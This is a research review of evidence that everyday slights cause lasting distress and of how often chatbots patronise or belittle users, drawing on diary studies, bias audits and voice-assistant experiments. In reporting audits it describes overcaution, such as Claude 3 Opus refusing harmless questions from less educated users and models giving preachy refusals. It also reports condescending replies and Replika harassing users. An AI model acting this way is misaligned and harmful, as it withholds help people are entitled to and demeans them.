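Booker (2013), in *Study finds Asian-Americans often feel racial 'microaggressions'*, describes a two-week diary study by Ong and colleagues, one of the first on such slights. The 152 participants, all Asian American first-year students, completed a daily checklist of 20 slights and answered questions about their emotions and health. Students who reported more slights than others also reported more negative emotions and more headaches, stomach aches and sore throats. Students also had more negative emotions and physical symptoms on days when they reported more slights than usual, and on the following day.

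The next-day result is evidence of carry-over, which a one-off survey can't provide, but it doesn't establish what caused what. A slight seems unlikely to cause a sore throat by the next morning, but a cold could easily cause both a sore throat and a short temper. Ong's team later wrote that slights and negative emotions in this study were linked in both directions, so low mood may also lead people to report more slights.

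*Stigma Consciousness, Racial Microaggressions, and Sleep Disturbance Among Asian Americans* (Ong, Cerrada and colleagues, 2017) used the same diaries to study sleep. The students slept worse, and for less time, on nights after they had reported more slights than usual. For each additional slight, sleep quality was 0.49 points lower on a five-point scale and sleep was 0.63 hours shorter. At that rate, a student who reported five more slights than usual would lose over three hours' sleep, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. A run of bad nights could also explain some of the link, if tired students are quicker to see slights and then sleep badly again.

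In *A Network Approach to Assessing the Relationship between Discrimination and Daily Emotion*, Deckard, Messamore and colleagues (2023) tested whether discrimination predicted emotions the next day and whether emotions predicted discrimination the next day. They analysed 1,008 daily reports from 81 students, nearly all Black or Latino, at a mostly White university in the American Midwest. Discrimination predicted more sadness (0.13), fear (0.10), hostility (0.09) and guilt (0.09) the next day, after adjusting for the previous day's emotions. These partial correlations are small. No emotion predicted discrimination the next day in the main analysis, although fear did when the researchers modelled each emotion separately.

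With 13 variables, the analysis had 156 possible links from one variable to another, and about eight would reach p < 0.05 by chance. But discrimination predicted five of the 12 other variables, all for the worse, where chance would produce fewer than one such link. This pattern is more convincing than the result for fear alone, which had a p-value of 0.045.

Strangely, however, the only emotion linked to discrimination on the day it happened was shyness. If slights hurt at once and the hurt then fades, the same-day effect should be the larger one. The strict test for same-day links may have hidden some, or people may feel worse after a night to think about what happened.

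These next-day effects also differ from the carry-over in the model. In the equation, yesterday's slight affects today's distress only through yesterday's distress, so it should not predict today's distress once researchers hold yesterday's distress constant. Deckard and colleagues did this, and discrimination still predicted how students felt the next day. That suggests a delayed reaction in addition to any leftover distress, unless the diaries failed to capture all of yesterday's distress. Estimating c requires knowing how strongly each emotion predicts itself the next day, but the published diagram omits those links.

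Other diary studies linked slights only to what people reported on the same day. Clifton and Zapolski (2023), in *Racial identity profiles among Black adolescents*, asked 48 Black adolescents about slights, mood, aggression and cannabis use for 14 days, and sorted them into four groups by how they thought about race. Those who saw being Black as central to who they were and positive, and believed that others viewed Black people negatively, seemed to be at less risk of aggression in connection with slights, but still at risk of depression and cannabis use. The groups averaged 12 people each, so the differences between them may not hold up in a larger sample. The same-day analysis also can't show whether the low mood followed the slights or how long it lasted.

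Clifton and Zapolski also summarise a two-week diary study by Seaton and Iida of 103 Black adolescents. Discrimination predicted more depressive symptoms the next day when participants felt more strongly than usual that other people viewed Black people negatively. Carry-over may therefore vary within one person, and a single value of c would average over periods of stronger and weaker carry-over.

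AJMC (2025), a medical news outlet, reports that recent diary research by Tynes, McGee and English linked online racial discrimination and algorithmic bias to anxiety and depressive symptoms the next day. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, reviewed intensive longitudinal studies of racial and ethnic discrimination among adolescents and young adults, and combined the within-person results from those that reported effect sizes. Combining studies helps with small samples, but it can't remove a bias they share, and most of these studies rely on the same person to report both the slights and the distress.

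Estimates of exposure also vary widely. Ong's students reported slights on 18% of days, or a little over once a week. Clifton and Zapolski cite a study in which Black adolescents reported an average of 2.5 discriminatory events a day. The psychologist Justin Lavner, in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, cites one that found about five. Some of this gap is expected because the groups and checklists differ. But the steady level in the model is proportional to exposure, so going from one slight a week to five a day multiplies it by 35.

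### Surveys several times a day

A diary completed at bedtime still depends on memory. Momentary surveys reduce this problem by asking people several times a day about the last few hours. But these surveys are demanding, and the two studies of Black adults described here had only 12 participants each.

In *Real-time racial discrimination, affective states, salivary cortisol and alpha-amylase in Black adults* (2022), Nam, Jeon and colleagues surveyed participants five times a day for a week and collected saliva four times a day for four days. They tested the saliva for cortisol, a stress hormone that is normally high in the morning and falls during the day. After a day with more discrimination than usual, participants woke with more cortisol (a standardised effect of 0.81). On days with more microaggressions than usual, their cortisol fell less steeply (−0.50), a pattern linked in earlier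 research to chronic stress.

The delayed effect came from discrimination in general, while the effect of microaggressions appeared on the same day, so the study offers little evidence that the effects of subtle slights carry over. The researchers also ran 48 tests, covering four measures of each of two substances, three predictors and two time lags, and two or three of those would look significant by chance. They calculated that their sample could reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 or more. In a study that small, only large estimates reach statistical significance, so 0.81 is probably too high.

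Nam, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Racial Discrimination, Sedentary Time, and Physical Activity in African Americans*, used the same survey schedule but also gave participants a motion sensor. Participants spent more time sitting on days when they reported more discrimination than usual (0.30). The extra sitting could be a reaction to discrimination, but all the participants had jobs, and workdays may involve both more sitting and more contact with people who discriminate. Three of the 12 participants reported no discrimination all week, so they had no better and worse days to compare.

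### Effects over years

Two larger studies followed Black children for years. *Longitudinal Effects of Racial Discrimination on Depressive Symptoms Among Black Youth* (Lavner, Hart and colleagues, 2021) draws on four surveys, over about two years, of 346 children in the rural South whose average age was almost 11. *Racial discrimination predicts depressive symptoms throughout adolescence among Black youth* (Lavner, Ong and colleagues, 2022) draws on surveys of 889 children in Georgia and Iowa at average ages of 10.6, 12.5, 15.7 and 18.8.

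Both teams examined differences between people and changes within each person. To isolate the latter, they used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which, as *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* explains, separates each person's typical level from departures from it. This shows whether a girl who faces more discrimination than is usual for her is later more depressed than usual.

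In both studies and both analyses, discrimination predicted more depressive symptoms at the next survey, but depressive symptoms did not predict more discrimination. This is better evidence against Lilienfeld's explanation than any of the one-off surveys, because a stable tendency to feel wronged can't produce the within-person result, though something that changed during those years still could. For example, if a boy's family moves to a hostile town where he has no friends, he may meet more discrimination and become depressed mainly because he is lonely.

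Lavner writes in the SPSP article that the effects were still visible two to three years later. Distress carrying over from day to day can't explain this, because even if 99% of each day's distress remained the next day, less than 3% would be left after a year. If discrimination does cause depression years later, it must change something longer-lasting than mood, such as a child's friendships or expectations of other people, or set off a depression that sustains itself.

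Studies of other topics using the same kind of model have had mixed results on whether distress persists from one survey to the next. *Longitudinal Change in Appearance-Related Social Media Consciousness and Depressive Symptoms* reports a carry-over of about 0.37 between surveys of 1,594 adolescents. In *Youth Perceived Social Support and Symptom Distress*, a young person who was more distressed than usual at one survey was no more likely to be so at the next. Neither result gives a value of c for the daily model, because depression can last for months, much longer than most bad moods.

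The link between discrimination and later depression may also differ between men and women. *Racial Discrimination during Adolescence Predicts Mental Health Deterioration in Adulthood* followed 681 Black youth until 2012. A rise in discrimination in 2002–2003 predicted a rise in depressive symptoms among men (0.23) but not women (−0.02). But a significant result for only one sex is weak evidence of a real difference, and Lavner's team found few differences between boys and girls in the larger sample of 889.

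These surveys are also a poor guide to subtle slights. Lavner's examples of the questions include whether anyone had insulted the child because of their race, or excluded them from an activity.

### Do slights hurt more as they accumulate?

There is little evidence for sensitisation, in which earlier mistreatment makes people more vulnerable. Before the diaries began in the sleep study, Ong's team measured stigma consciousness, which is how much people expect others to stereotype them. Students with high scores did not report more slights than other students, but their sleep suffered more after a day with slights. The researchers considered this consistent with sensitisation.

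But they measured expectations, and people can expect prejudice for reasons other than having experienced a lot of it. A more direct test is whether students who experienced more slights on average reacted more strongly to each one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26 for sleep quality). Two weeks of diaries can't show much about the effects of a lifetime of exposure, so this doesn't rule out sensitisation either.

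In a 21-day diary study of 317 Mexican-origin adolescents, Park, Wang and colleagues found that anger and watchfulness for racism each helped explain the link between a day's discrimination and distress. This suggests how sensitisation might work, since someone who stays on guard after one slight could well react more strongly to the next, but the study did not establish that this happens.

Valentino, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Family-level moderators of daily associations between discrimination and distress among Mexican-origin youth*, studied what made the reaction stronger or weaker in the same group. Adolescents who described their families as close were less distressed by discrimination, but those whose parents described the family as close were more distressed. Perhaps parents bring the family closer when a child is already struggling. In the model, b varies from person to person,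 and it isn't obvious in advance whose b will be high.

*Within-Person Fluctuations in Ethnic–Racial Affect and Discrimination-Based Stress* (Gonçalves, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the limited evidence on belonging. The researchers surveyed pupils at a mostly Black high school in Chicago every Friday for 16 weeks about how upset they felt over discrimination and how they felt about their own ethnic or racial group, including their sense of belonging to it. The two feelings were more closely linked among pupils who were more upset by discrimination on average, as one would expect if repeated discrimination made people more sensitive.

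That reading has two problems. The researchers asked pupils how upset they were rather than what had happened to them, so a high average may reflect a strong reaction to a few incidents. They also excluded 36 pupils whose feelings about their group barely changed from week to week. Discrimination seems to have affected those pupils' sense of belonging least, so the results from the remaining 133 probably overstate the link.

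In the longest test, a study of 889 children, the link between discrimination and later depression stayed about the same throughout adolescence. It should have strengthened by the late teens if children had become much more sensitive to discrimination, or weakened if they had become much more used to it. But it could also have stayed the same because some children grew more sensitive while others got used to it.

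### From racism to ableism

The research described here concerns race and ethnicity, so the idea that ableist slights accumulate is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because lying awake over a remark and staying on guard for the next are not specific to race. Carry-over could even be higher for disabled people who depend on the relatives or carers who slight them, since they can't avoid seeing them again.

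But disability also makes the diary evidence harder to interpret, because pain and fatigue often vary from day to day. On a bad day, a woman with arthritis may feel low, take offence more easily and receive more unwanted help because she is visibly struggling. Her diary would then link slights to distress even if the slights had no effect on her mood, and researchers couldn't tell the difference unless they also recorded her symptoms every day.

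The harm may also depend on whether a person connects the slight with their group. Ong's team cites a study by Wang, Leu and Shoda in which everyday slights harmed Asian Americans far less when the slights had nothing to do with race. If the same is true of disability, a chatbot that talks down to everyone would have a smaller immediate effect on a disabled user than one whose condescension the user attributes to their disability.

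## How often do chatbots belittle or patronise the people who use them?

Chatbots do patronise people, but there is no good estimate of how often. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, conceded in March 2026 that its most-used model could sound overbearing. In tests, researchers have also found that chatbots' replies change, sometimes drastically, when a user mentions autism, writes in a non-standard dialect or says they have little schooling. These tests show which users are likely to be slighted, but not how often that happens in an ordinary week, because the researchers wrote the users' messages themselves.

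### "Stop. Take a breath."

On 3 March 2026 OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.2 Instant, the model behind most everyday ChatGPT conversations, with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI admitted in its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), that the old model could come across as overbearing or make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or feelings. It gave "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of the phrases it was cutting back.

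The announcement includes sample replies from both models. One user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by telling them that they are "not broken". The question doesn't suggest that they thought they were, so the reply is patronising. It is also well-meant, like many of the slights that disabled people report from strangers.

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that, before the update, users complained on Reddit that ChatGPT made them feel "infantilized" because it assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information. It told people to "stop spiraling", and some users cancelled their subscriptions over the tone.

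The complaints and OpenAI's admission are strong evidence that these replies reached many people, but neither shows how often they occurred. People who post about a chatbot's tone are mostly those it has annoyed. OpenAI offered only sample replies to show the change in tone, although it did measure other changes. For example, it reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, when it could search the web, made up facts 26.8% less often than earlier models on questions about subjects such as medicine and law.

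Those samples suggest a smaller change than the announcement implies. The new model's answer about San Francisco drops the opening line but still contains three reassurances about the user, who had asked about the city. These are that people's trouble there is not usually "because there's something wrong with them", that the user "might not be the problem", and that the cause is "Not a personal failure".

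In another sample, a user asks for help calculating the path of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant begins by saying it can't help anyone hit a real target, and ends by asking whether the question is about a game, a story, physics or real archery. Users called replies like this preachy. This reply could count as a slight because it implies that the user may be dangerous, but it isn't patronising, because it doesn't treat the user as incapable.

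Models probably soothe people who are fine partly because distress is rare, so even a fairly accurate model will mostly soothe people who aren't distressed. In an invented example, 10 in every 1,000 conversations come from someone in distress, and a model soothes 90% of those people and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. It then soothes 9 people who are distressed and about 50 who aren't, so about 85% of its soothing is misplaced. A company can reduce these mistakes by making the model less ready to soothe, but the model will then miss more of the people who need soothing.

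### OpenAI's rule against condescension

The tone of GPT-5.2 Instant broke a rule OpenAI had already published. In its October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to avoid "condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language" and to help people without over-explaining or diagnosing.

In the trivial example given with the rule, a user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state, and the bad reply points out that it is technically a commonwealth. Other examples in the document are closer to microaggressions. When a user says they got into law school, the bad reply congratulates them, then warns that it's a lot of work and asks whether they feel ready. When another asks for help with algebra while a television is on in the background, the bad reply suggests turning it off first. Many disabled people would recognise the law school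 reply, because they hear doubts about whether they can cope when they share good news.

The rule is weak compared with others in the document. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), rules about tone and style are defaults, which a model may set aside when the context suggests that the user or the company running the chatbot wants something different. This makes sense, since some people ask a chatbot to mock them for fun. But it also means a business could build a condescending chatbot on an OpenAI model without breaking any of the firmer rules.

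OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec. One reason it gives is that it tries to write the document up to about three months ahead of what its models do. That doesn't convincingly explain GPT-5.2 Instant's behaviour, because it was still the standard model more than four months after OpenAI published this version of the rule. Another reason OpenAI gives fits better: training can accidentally teach a model to break the rules. For instance, a model that learns to comfort distressed users may go on to comfort everybody.

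### Do models follow the rule?

Two tests have measured how well models follow rules of this kind. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including rules against condescension and, explicitly, microaggressions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 20 test messages for each rule. The 16 models answered them, and other models judged whether each answer complied.

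Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's models followed OpenAI's rules 76% of the time, and Google's models followed Google's rules 64% of the time, as judged in each case by a model from the same company. These are averages over dozens of rules on matters as different as privacy and formatting, so they don't show how often any model was condescending. The test also exaggerates how often models break the rules in normal use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose the test messages partly by how badly GPT-4.1 had answered them, in order to get a mix of good and bad replies. It is still useful for comparing models.

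They did look closely at one related rule, OpenAI's instruction that refusals should be short and never preachy. Most models from other companies did badly on it. When asked to write a message that would trick a named marketing manager into entering his details on a fake website, GPT-4.1 declined in one sentence. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash called the request dangerous and unethical, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained at some length what was wrong with it. All the judges decided that both longer replies broke the rule. Few people would say that these replies slighted someone attempting fraud, though, so a model can break a company's rule on tone without wronging anyone.

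OpenAI published its own test the same month it changed ChatGPT's tone. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, graded each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, from 2024, complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%. The slower models that reason before they answer did slightly better, at 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

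Newer models follow OpenAI's rules better than GPT-4o did, but most of the improvement came with GPT-5, and the two-point difference between GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant could easily be chance. The results also leave out GPT-5.2 Instant, the model that users complained about, so they can't show whether the change of tone worked. The test is also a poor measure of condescension because it has fewer than three conversations for each point in the rules. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the conversations by how often such situations occur.

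### Advice to autistic users

In a study of autism, Wohn and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how a user's disability affects the way models treat them. They started from 12 common stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma to match each one. In the dilemma for introversion, colleagues have invited the user for drinks after work, but the user feels drained and isn't sure about going. Six models then each rewrote every dilemma in 20 ways, making 120 versions per stereotype.

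Each model answered every version ten times when the prompt included a statement that the user was autistic and ten times when it did not. Each time, the model had to pick one of two options, such as declining the invitation or joining the group. The table gives the share of replies that advised declining an invitation and the share that advised against pursuing a date or romance.

| Model | Decline the invitation: autism mentioned | Decline the invitation: not mentioned | Avoid romance: autism mentioned | Avoid romance: not mentioned |
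|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 16% | 57% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 34% | 30% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% | 40% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 37% | 46% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 40% | 69% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 44% | 40% | 33% |

All six models advised autistic users to decline invitations far more often. Across all replies about invitations, the share advising the user to decline roughly doubled, from 35% to 74%. Wohn and colleagues give a higher figure, 2.4 times, because they averaged the models' ratios, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's nearly fivefold increase raised that average. The differences for romance were smaller, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference could be due to chance.

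These results are troubling because equally tired users got different advice if they were autistic. The advice to stay at home is not insulting in itself, especially when someone has just said they are exhausted. Mentioning autism also made the models more likely to recommend a familiar choice over a new one. In dilemmas such as whether to suggest a favourite film or try a friend's choice, DeepSeek-V3 recommended the favourite in 73% of replies to autistic users and 20% of replies to other users.

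Disclosing autism made no difference in a test of one of the most insulting stereotypes about disabled people, that they must be less intelligent. In the test, the user is struggling with a hard problem at work and doubts that they are clever enough to solve it. The models advised passing the problem to someone else in about 60% of replies, whether or not the user said they were autistic. That rate may itself be discouraging.

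It is also unclear how far the models were relying on stereotypes. Wohn and colleagues tested this by sending the same dilemmas from users who said they had the stereotyped trait, such as introversion, and from users who said they had the opposite trait. If a model treats "autistic" as another word for "introverted", the two descriptions should change its advice most on the same dilemmas. For invitations, this was partly true of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a correlation of 0.55. But averaged over all 12 stereotypes, the correlations for the six models ranged from 0.01 to 0.33.

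So something else must explain much of the change. Wohn and colleagues point to pathologisation, or treating autism as a medical problem, and sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. A person who complains of tiredness and then mentions autism may appear to be asking for permission to stay in. A model that then advises staying in may have correctly inferred what the user wants, or may have assumed that autistic people always want to stay in.

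The interviews show why the number of such replies is not a reliable count of slights. Participants first saw bar charts of the models' choices, and one assumed that the reasoning behind those choices was condescending. After reading a model's explanation, which focused on the autistic person's comfort, the participant decided that assumption had been too harsh. Wording could also make a reply seem worse. Another participant found one reply so cold that he asked whether it was meant for Spock, the unemotional alien in *Star Trek*. He also noticed that the models praised non-autistic users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in.

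The study has two other limits. Real users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two options, and a chatbot replying freely could suggest going for one drink and leaving early. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have released several generations since.

Bias also appears outside forced choices. In *On Speakers’ Identities, Autism Self-Disclosures and LLM-Powered Robots*, Hoehn, Philippy and Andre used public Instagram comments to create neurodivergent users who either disclosed their identity or hid it. They had four open-source models write stories, write dialogue and answer questions from documents, and found bias in how every model portrayed these users on every task. Biased portrayal includes more than condescension, so this result supports the general pattern but doesn't add to the count of slights.

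### Earlier audits

Earlier studies found similar problems in models that are now obsolete. In 2023 Gadiraju and colleagues at Google ran 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and discussed its answers. The participants rarely called an answer blatantly offensive, but they objected to subtler things they knew from films and their own lives, such as stories in which a disabled person exists to inspire others or waits for a non-disabled person to rescue them. This is direct evidence that disabled people recognise slights in a chatbot's replies. But the participants were deliberately asking about disability, so the study doesn't show how often slights occur in everyday requests, such as for a recipe or a letter to the council.

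In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and African American English, and asked native speakers to rate the replies. The raters judged replies to the eight non-standard varieties 15% worse for condescension and 25% worse for demeaning content than replies to standard American and British English. These percentages compare ratings, so they don't show what share of the replies were condescending or demeaning.

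In the same study, GPT-4 understood the texts better than GPT-3.5 and sounded warmer, but its replies contained 18% more stereotyping. Newer models therefore don't necessarily solve the problem. A model can evidently become friendlier but less respectful, as users of GPT-5.2 Instant later found.

Also in 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether models treat less educated people worse. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 factual and scientific questions, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native speakers of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% of its refusals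 to highly educated users.

These numbers come closer than the others to a rate. If 11% of questions led to a refusal and 44% of the refusals were condescending, these users got a condescending refusal to about one question in 20. That is a lot for anyone who uses a chatbot daily. But the result is for the worst-affected users of one model, on harmless questions that had correct answers. Few people tell a chatbot how little schooling they had, although a model may infer it from their spelling.

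### Why shared conversations give no rate

Studying real conversations instead of invented ones would avoid some of these problems, but how researchers obtain them matters. The largest collection of bad behaviour by a chatbot towards its users concerns Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner. Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts that about 10,000 users had posted on Reddit, and sorted the harmful behaviour into six categories, including harassment, verbal abuse and "relational transgression", such as manipulation or claims of infidelity.

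Much of this is open abuse rather than the mild condescension found in the audits. The excerpts prove that a commercial chatbot has insulted and harassed its users, but not how often, because the users chose what to post and nobody knows how many ordinary exchanges they left out.

We also can't tell from the excerpts whether abuse is more common than condescension. For example, a chatbot might send 1,000 insulting replies and 10,000 mildly patronising ones. Users might post one in ten of the insults on Reddit, because they are shocking or funny, but only one in a thousand of the patronising replies, because there is little to say about them. Reddit would then have 100 insults and 10 patronising replies, even though the chatbot sent ten times as many patronising replies as insults.

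This bias makes small slights particularly hard to study, because people rarely report a reply that seems barely worth mentioning. The complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant are an exception, probably because so many users got the same stock phrases that the phrases became a joke.

### From a rate to a number of slights

Even a low rate of slights can add up for someone who uses a chatbot a lot. If a share p of replies are slights and a user receives n replies a day, the chance of meeting at least one slight that day is:

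1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that one reply in 100 is a slight and a user receives 20 replies a day. The chance that all 20 are free of slights is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the user meets at least one slight on about 18% of days. Over 30 days, the user can expect six slights in 600 replies. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. None of these rates is an estimate of how often real chatbots slight users.

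| Slights per 1,000 replies | Days with at least one slight | Expected slights in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 18% | 6 |
| 50 | 64% | 30 |
| 100 | 88% | 60 |

By coincidence, the Asian American students in Ong's diary study also reported slights on 18% of days. A chatbot that slighted its users in one reply out of 100 would therefore add slights on about as many days as those students noticed them from other people. This comparison overstates the chatbot's importance, though, because it counts all of the chatbot's slights but only the slights that the students noticed.

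Slights probably come in clusters, although the formula treats them as random. A user who asks about a medical condition may get four patronising replies in a row and then none for weeks. If slights always came in fours, the same user would still average six a month but would receive them on only about 5% of days. This affects how much time people have to recover between bad days, which matters if distress carries over.

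Slights are also likely to be concentrated on certain people. An average of one slight per 100 replies could mean that everyone gets that many, or that a tenth of users get ten per 100 and the rest get none. In the second case, that tenth would meet a slight on 88% of days and receive 60 a month. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each slight adds 0.05 standard deviations of distress and 90% of the distress remains the next day. The added distress would level off at 0.1 standard deviations for a user with average exposure, which is barely detectable, but at a full standard deviation for a user in the most exposed tenth. The average effect across all users could therefore be small even if a minority suffered badly.

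The audits give some idea of who that minority might be, but estimating how often those users are slighted requires knowing how often they ask the questions that researchers tested. Across the six models, mentioning autism raised the share of replies that advised declining a social invitation by 39 percentage points. For an autistic user who asks a chatbot about an invitation once a week, that would mean between one and two extra replies a month advising them to decline. If half of those struck the user as infantilising, even this large bias would produce less than one slight a month.

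The user may well get other biased answers, since they also ask about work, health and travel, and nobody has measured the bias across everything people ask about. Memory could make such answers more frequent. In the audits, the chatbot knew a user was autistic only if the message said so, but many chatbots now remember such facts, so a person who mentions autism once may get the more cautious advice from then on without knowing why. One person whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed had thought of this, and said they might disclose their autism only in a temporary chat that ChatGPT would not remember.

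## Does a slight hurt when it comes from a machine?

A slight from a machine can hurt, at least for a few minutes. In the most relevant experiment, Black participants felt worse after a voice assistant kept failing to understand them, while white participants who experienced the same failures mostly did not. Other experiments found that blunt chatbots irritate people and that people feel left out when a computer ignores them. But these experiments measured feelings during or right after a single session, and very few compared a machine with a person doing the same thing.

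### A voice assistant that kept mishearing

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), by Wenzel and colleagues, reports an experiment with 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology. Each joined a video call to try what they were told was a new voice assistant, ready for market. A researcher was actually playing prepared answers in a synthetic voice, so the team could decide in advance which requests would fail.

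Participants made 14 requests, including three to warm up, for things such as the weather, a restaurant, a song and a pancake timer. The assistant got five requests wrong (35.7%) for a randomly chosen half of the participants and one (7.1%) for the other half. Sometimes it replied "I didn't understand what you said." Other times it misheard, and offered "Hello" by Adele instead of Lionel Richie's song, or set the timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

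Participants then rated the assistant and their own mood, self-consciousness, self-esteem and collective self-esteem (how they feel about the groups they belong to). The table compares people whose assistant failed five times with people whose assistant failed once.

| Outcome | Black participants after five failures | White participants after five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | Higher | Little difference |
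| Positive mood | Lower | Little difference |
| Individual self-esteem | Lower | Lower, but by less |
| Collective self-esteem | Lower | Little difference |
| Rating of the assistant | Lower (4.46, against 5.30 after one failure) | No significant difference (5.06, against 4.77) |

The differences for Black participants were statistically significant. Wenzel and colleagues also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety, but their summary of the effects doesn't include it.

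Black participants' lower rating of the faulty assistant is a large effect (d of about 0.96). But the assistant got five requests wrong, so a low rating is fair and isn't a sign of injury. The results for self-esteem and self-consciousness are better measures of harm.

### How far the result goes

The experiment avoids the main weakness of the surveys. Lilienfeld argued that anxious or irritable people report more slights, but here the researchers chose at random who got the faulty assistant. The comparison with white participants also helps rule out the simplest explanation, that a bad product annoys everyone. The same failures apparently meant something different to Black participants, perhaps because other people had treated their speech as a fault. The researchers couldn't assign race at random, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how well their own assistants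 usually worked.

The groups were also small. Wenzel and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming an effect size of 0.69, based on earlier reviews of microaggression research. If that figure is a d, it was higher than earlier findings suggest. The average correlation of 0.20 in Lui and Quezada's review is equivalent to a d of about 0.4, and Emmer and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.25 for a single discriminatory event.

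With 27 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.25, the experiment would have had only a 14% chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been more than double the true effect. The results also don't independently confirm one another, since someone in a low mood will probably report low self-esteem too.

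White participants rated the faulty assistant 0.35 standard deviations higher than the better one. They are unlikely to have preferred it because it failed, so the difference shows how much chance can affect ratings in groups this small.

Two details of the procedure may have made the failures hurt more than they would at home. The researcher told participants beforehand that the assistant "accurately hears everything you say to it". Anyone who believed this and then heard "I don't understand what you are saying" had little reason to blame anything but their own speech. The researcher also stayed on the call, with camera and microphone off, so participants knew that a stranger might be listening. White participants went through the same procedure, so neither detail explains the racial difference by itself, but both could have enlarged it.

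A speech recognition error also differs from the slights that chatbots produce. "I didn't understand what you said" isn't disparaging or patronising in itself, and hurts only through what the listener takes it to imply. A typed chatbot can't mishear an accent, and when it gives a disabled user a patronising reply, it has usually interpreted the user's words correctly.

The failure rate is open to question too. The team based it on research by Koenecke and colleagues, who found that speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. But an assistant can often carry out a request despite a misheard word, so getting a third of the words wrong doesn't mean failing a third of the requests.

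An experiment with five failures in one session can't show whether the effect lasts until the evening, let alone whether it builds up. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledged this and had already begun a field study with diaries, usage logs and repeated measurements, partly to find out whether repeated errors contribute to depression and anxiety. They don't seem to have published its results, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the original experiment.

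### What users say about being misheard

Accounts from daily life suggest that people also react this way outside the laboratory. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African American users to record their experiences with voice technology over two weeks. When the technology made errors, 23 felt frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. Six said that their race came to mind. Twenty-eight had changed how they spoke in order to be understood, and many resented having to.

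These numbers can't show how common such reactions are. Mengesha and colleagues recruited only people who already believed that the way they spoke caused errors, and asked them to describe bad experiences. The study also had no white participants for comparison. Some of the anger was about practical consequences that would annoy anyone, such as one participant's phone calling the wrong person.

Most participants blamed the technology, and only five blamed their own speech. That is encouraging, because people who blame a device's design have less reason to think badly of themselves. But knowing the cause may not be enough to protect them. In *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), speakers of several American dialects often took recognition failures as a sign that they were inadequate, even though they knew the systems had not been built for them.

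Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, interviewed 16 people in Pittsburgh, most of whom identified with more than one language or culture, and all of whom had had bad experiences with voice assistants. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* lists the six kinds of harm they identified:

- emotional harm
- harm to a person's cultural identity
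- conflict with other people, for example after a misdirected call
- extra effort, such as putting on a different accent
- paying full price for a product that works less well
- physical danger, as when a navigation system misunderstands a driver

Only the first two resemble the harm that psychologists attribute to microaggressions. The other four happen because the assistant fails at its job. A correct answer in a condescending tone would cause few of those problems, so the list probably overstates the harm a patronising reply can do.

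Wenzel suggested to the university that Black users react more strongly because experiences of being misunderstood "build up". This would explain the racial difference in the experiment, but the difference could also arise if Black participants had more reason to connect the failures with their race, even if earlier failures had done them no lasting damage.

### Blunt, condescending and prejudiced chatbots

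No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned disabled people to a language model that patronises them, but researchers have tested unkind machines for other purposes. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), for example, describes an experiment done as part of validating a model of chatbot personality. Participants were randomly assigned to versions of a film-recommendation chatbot, one of which used aggressive humour.

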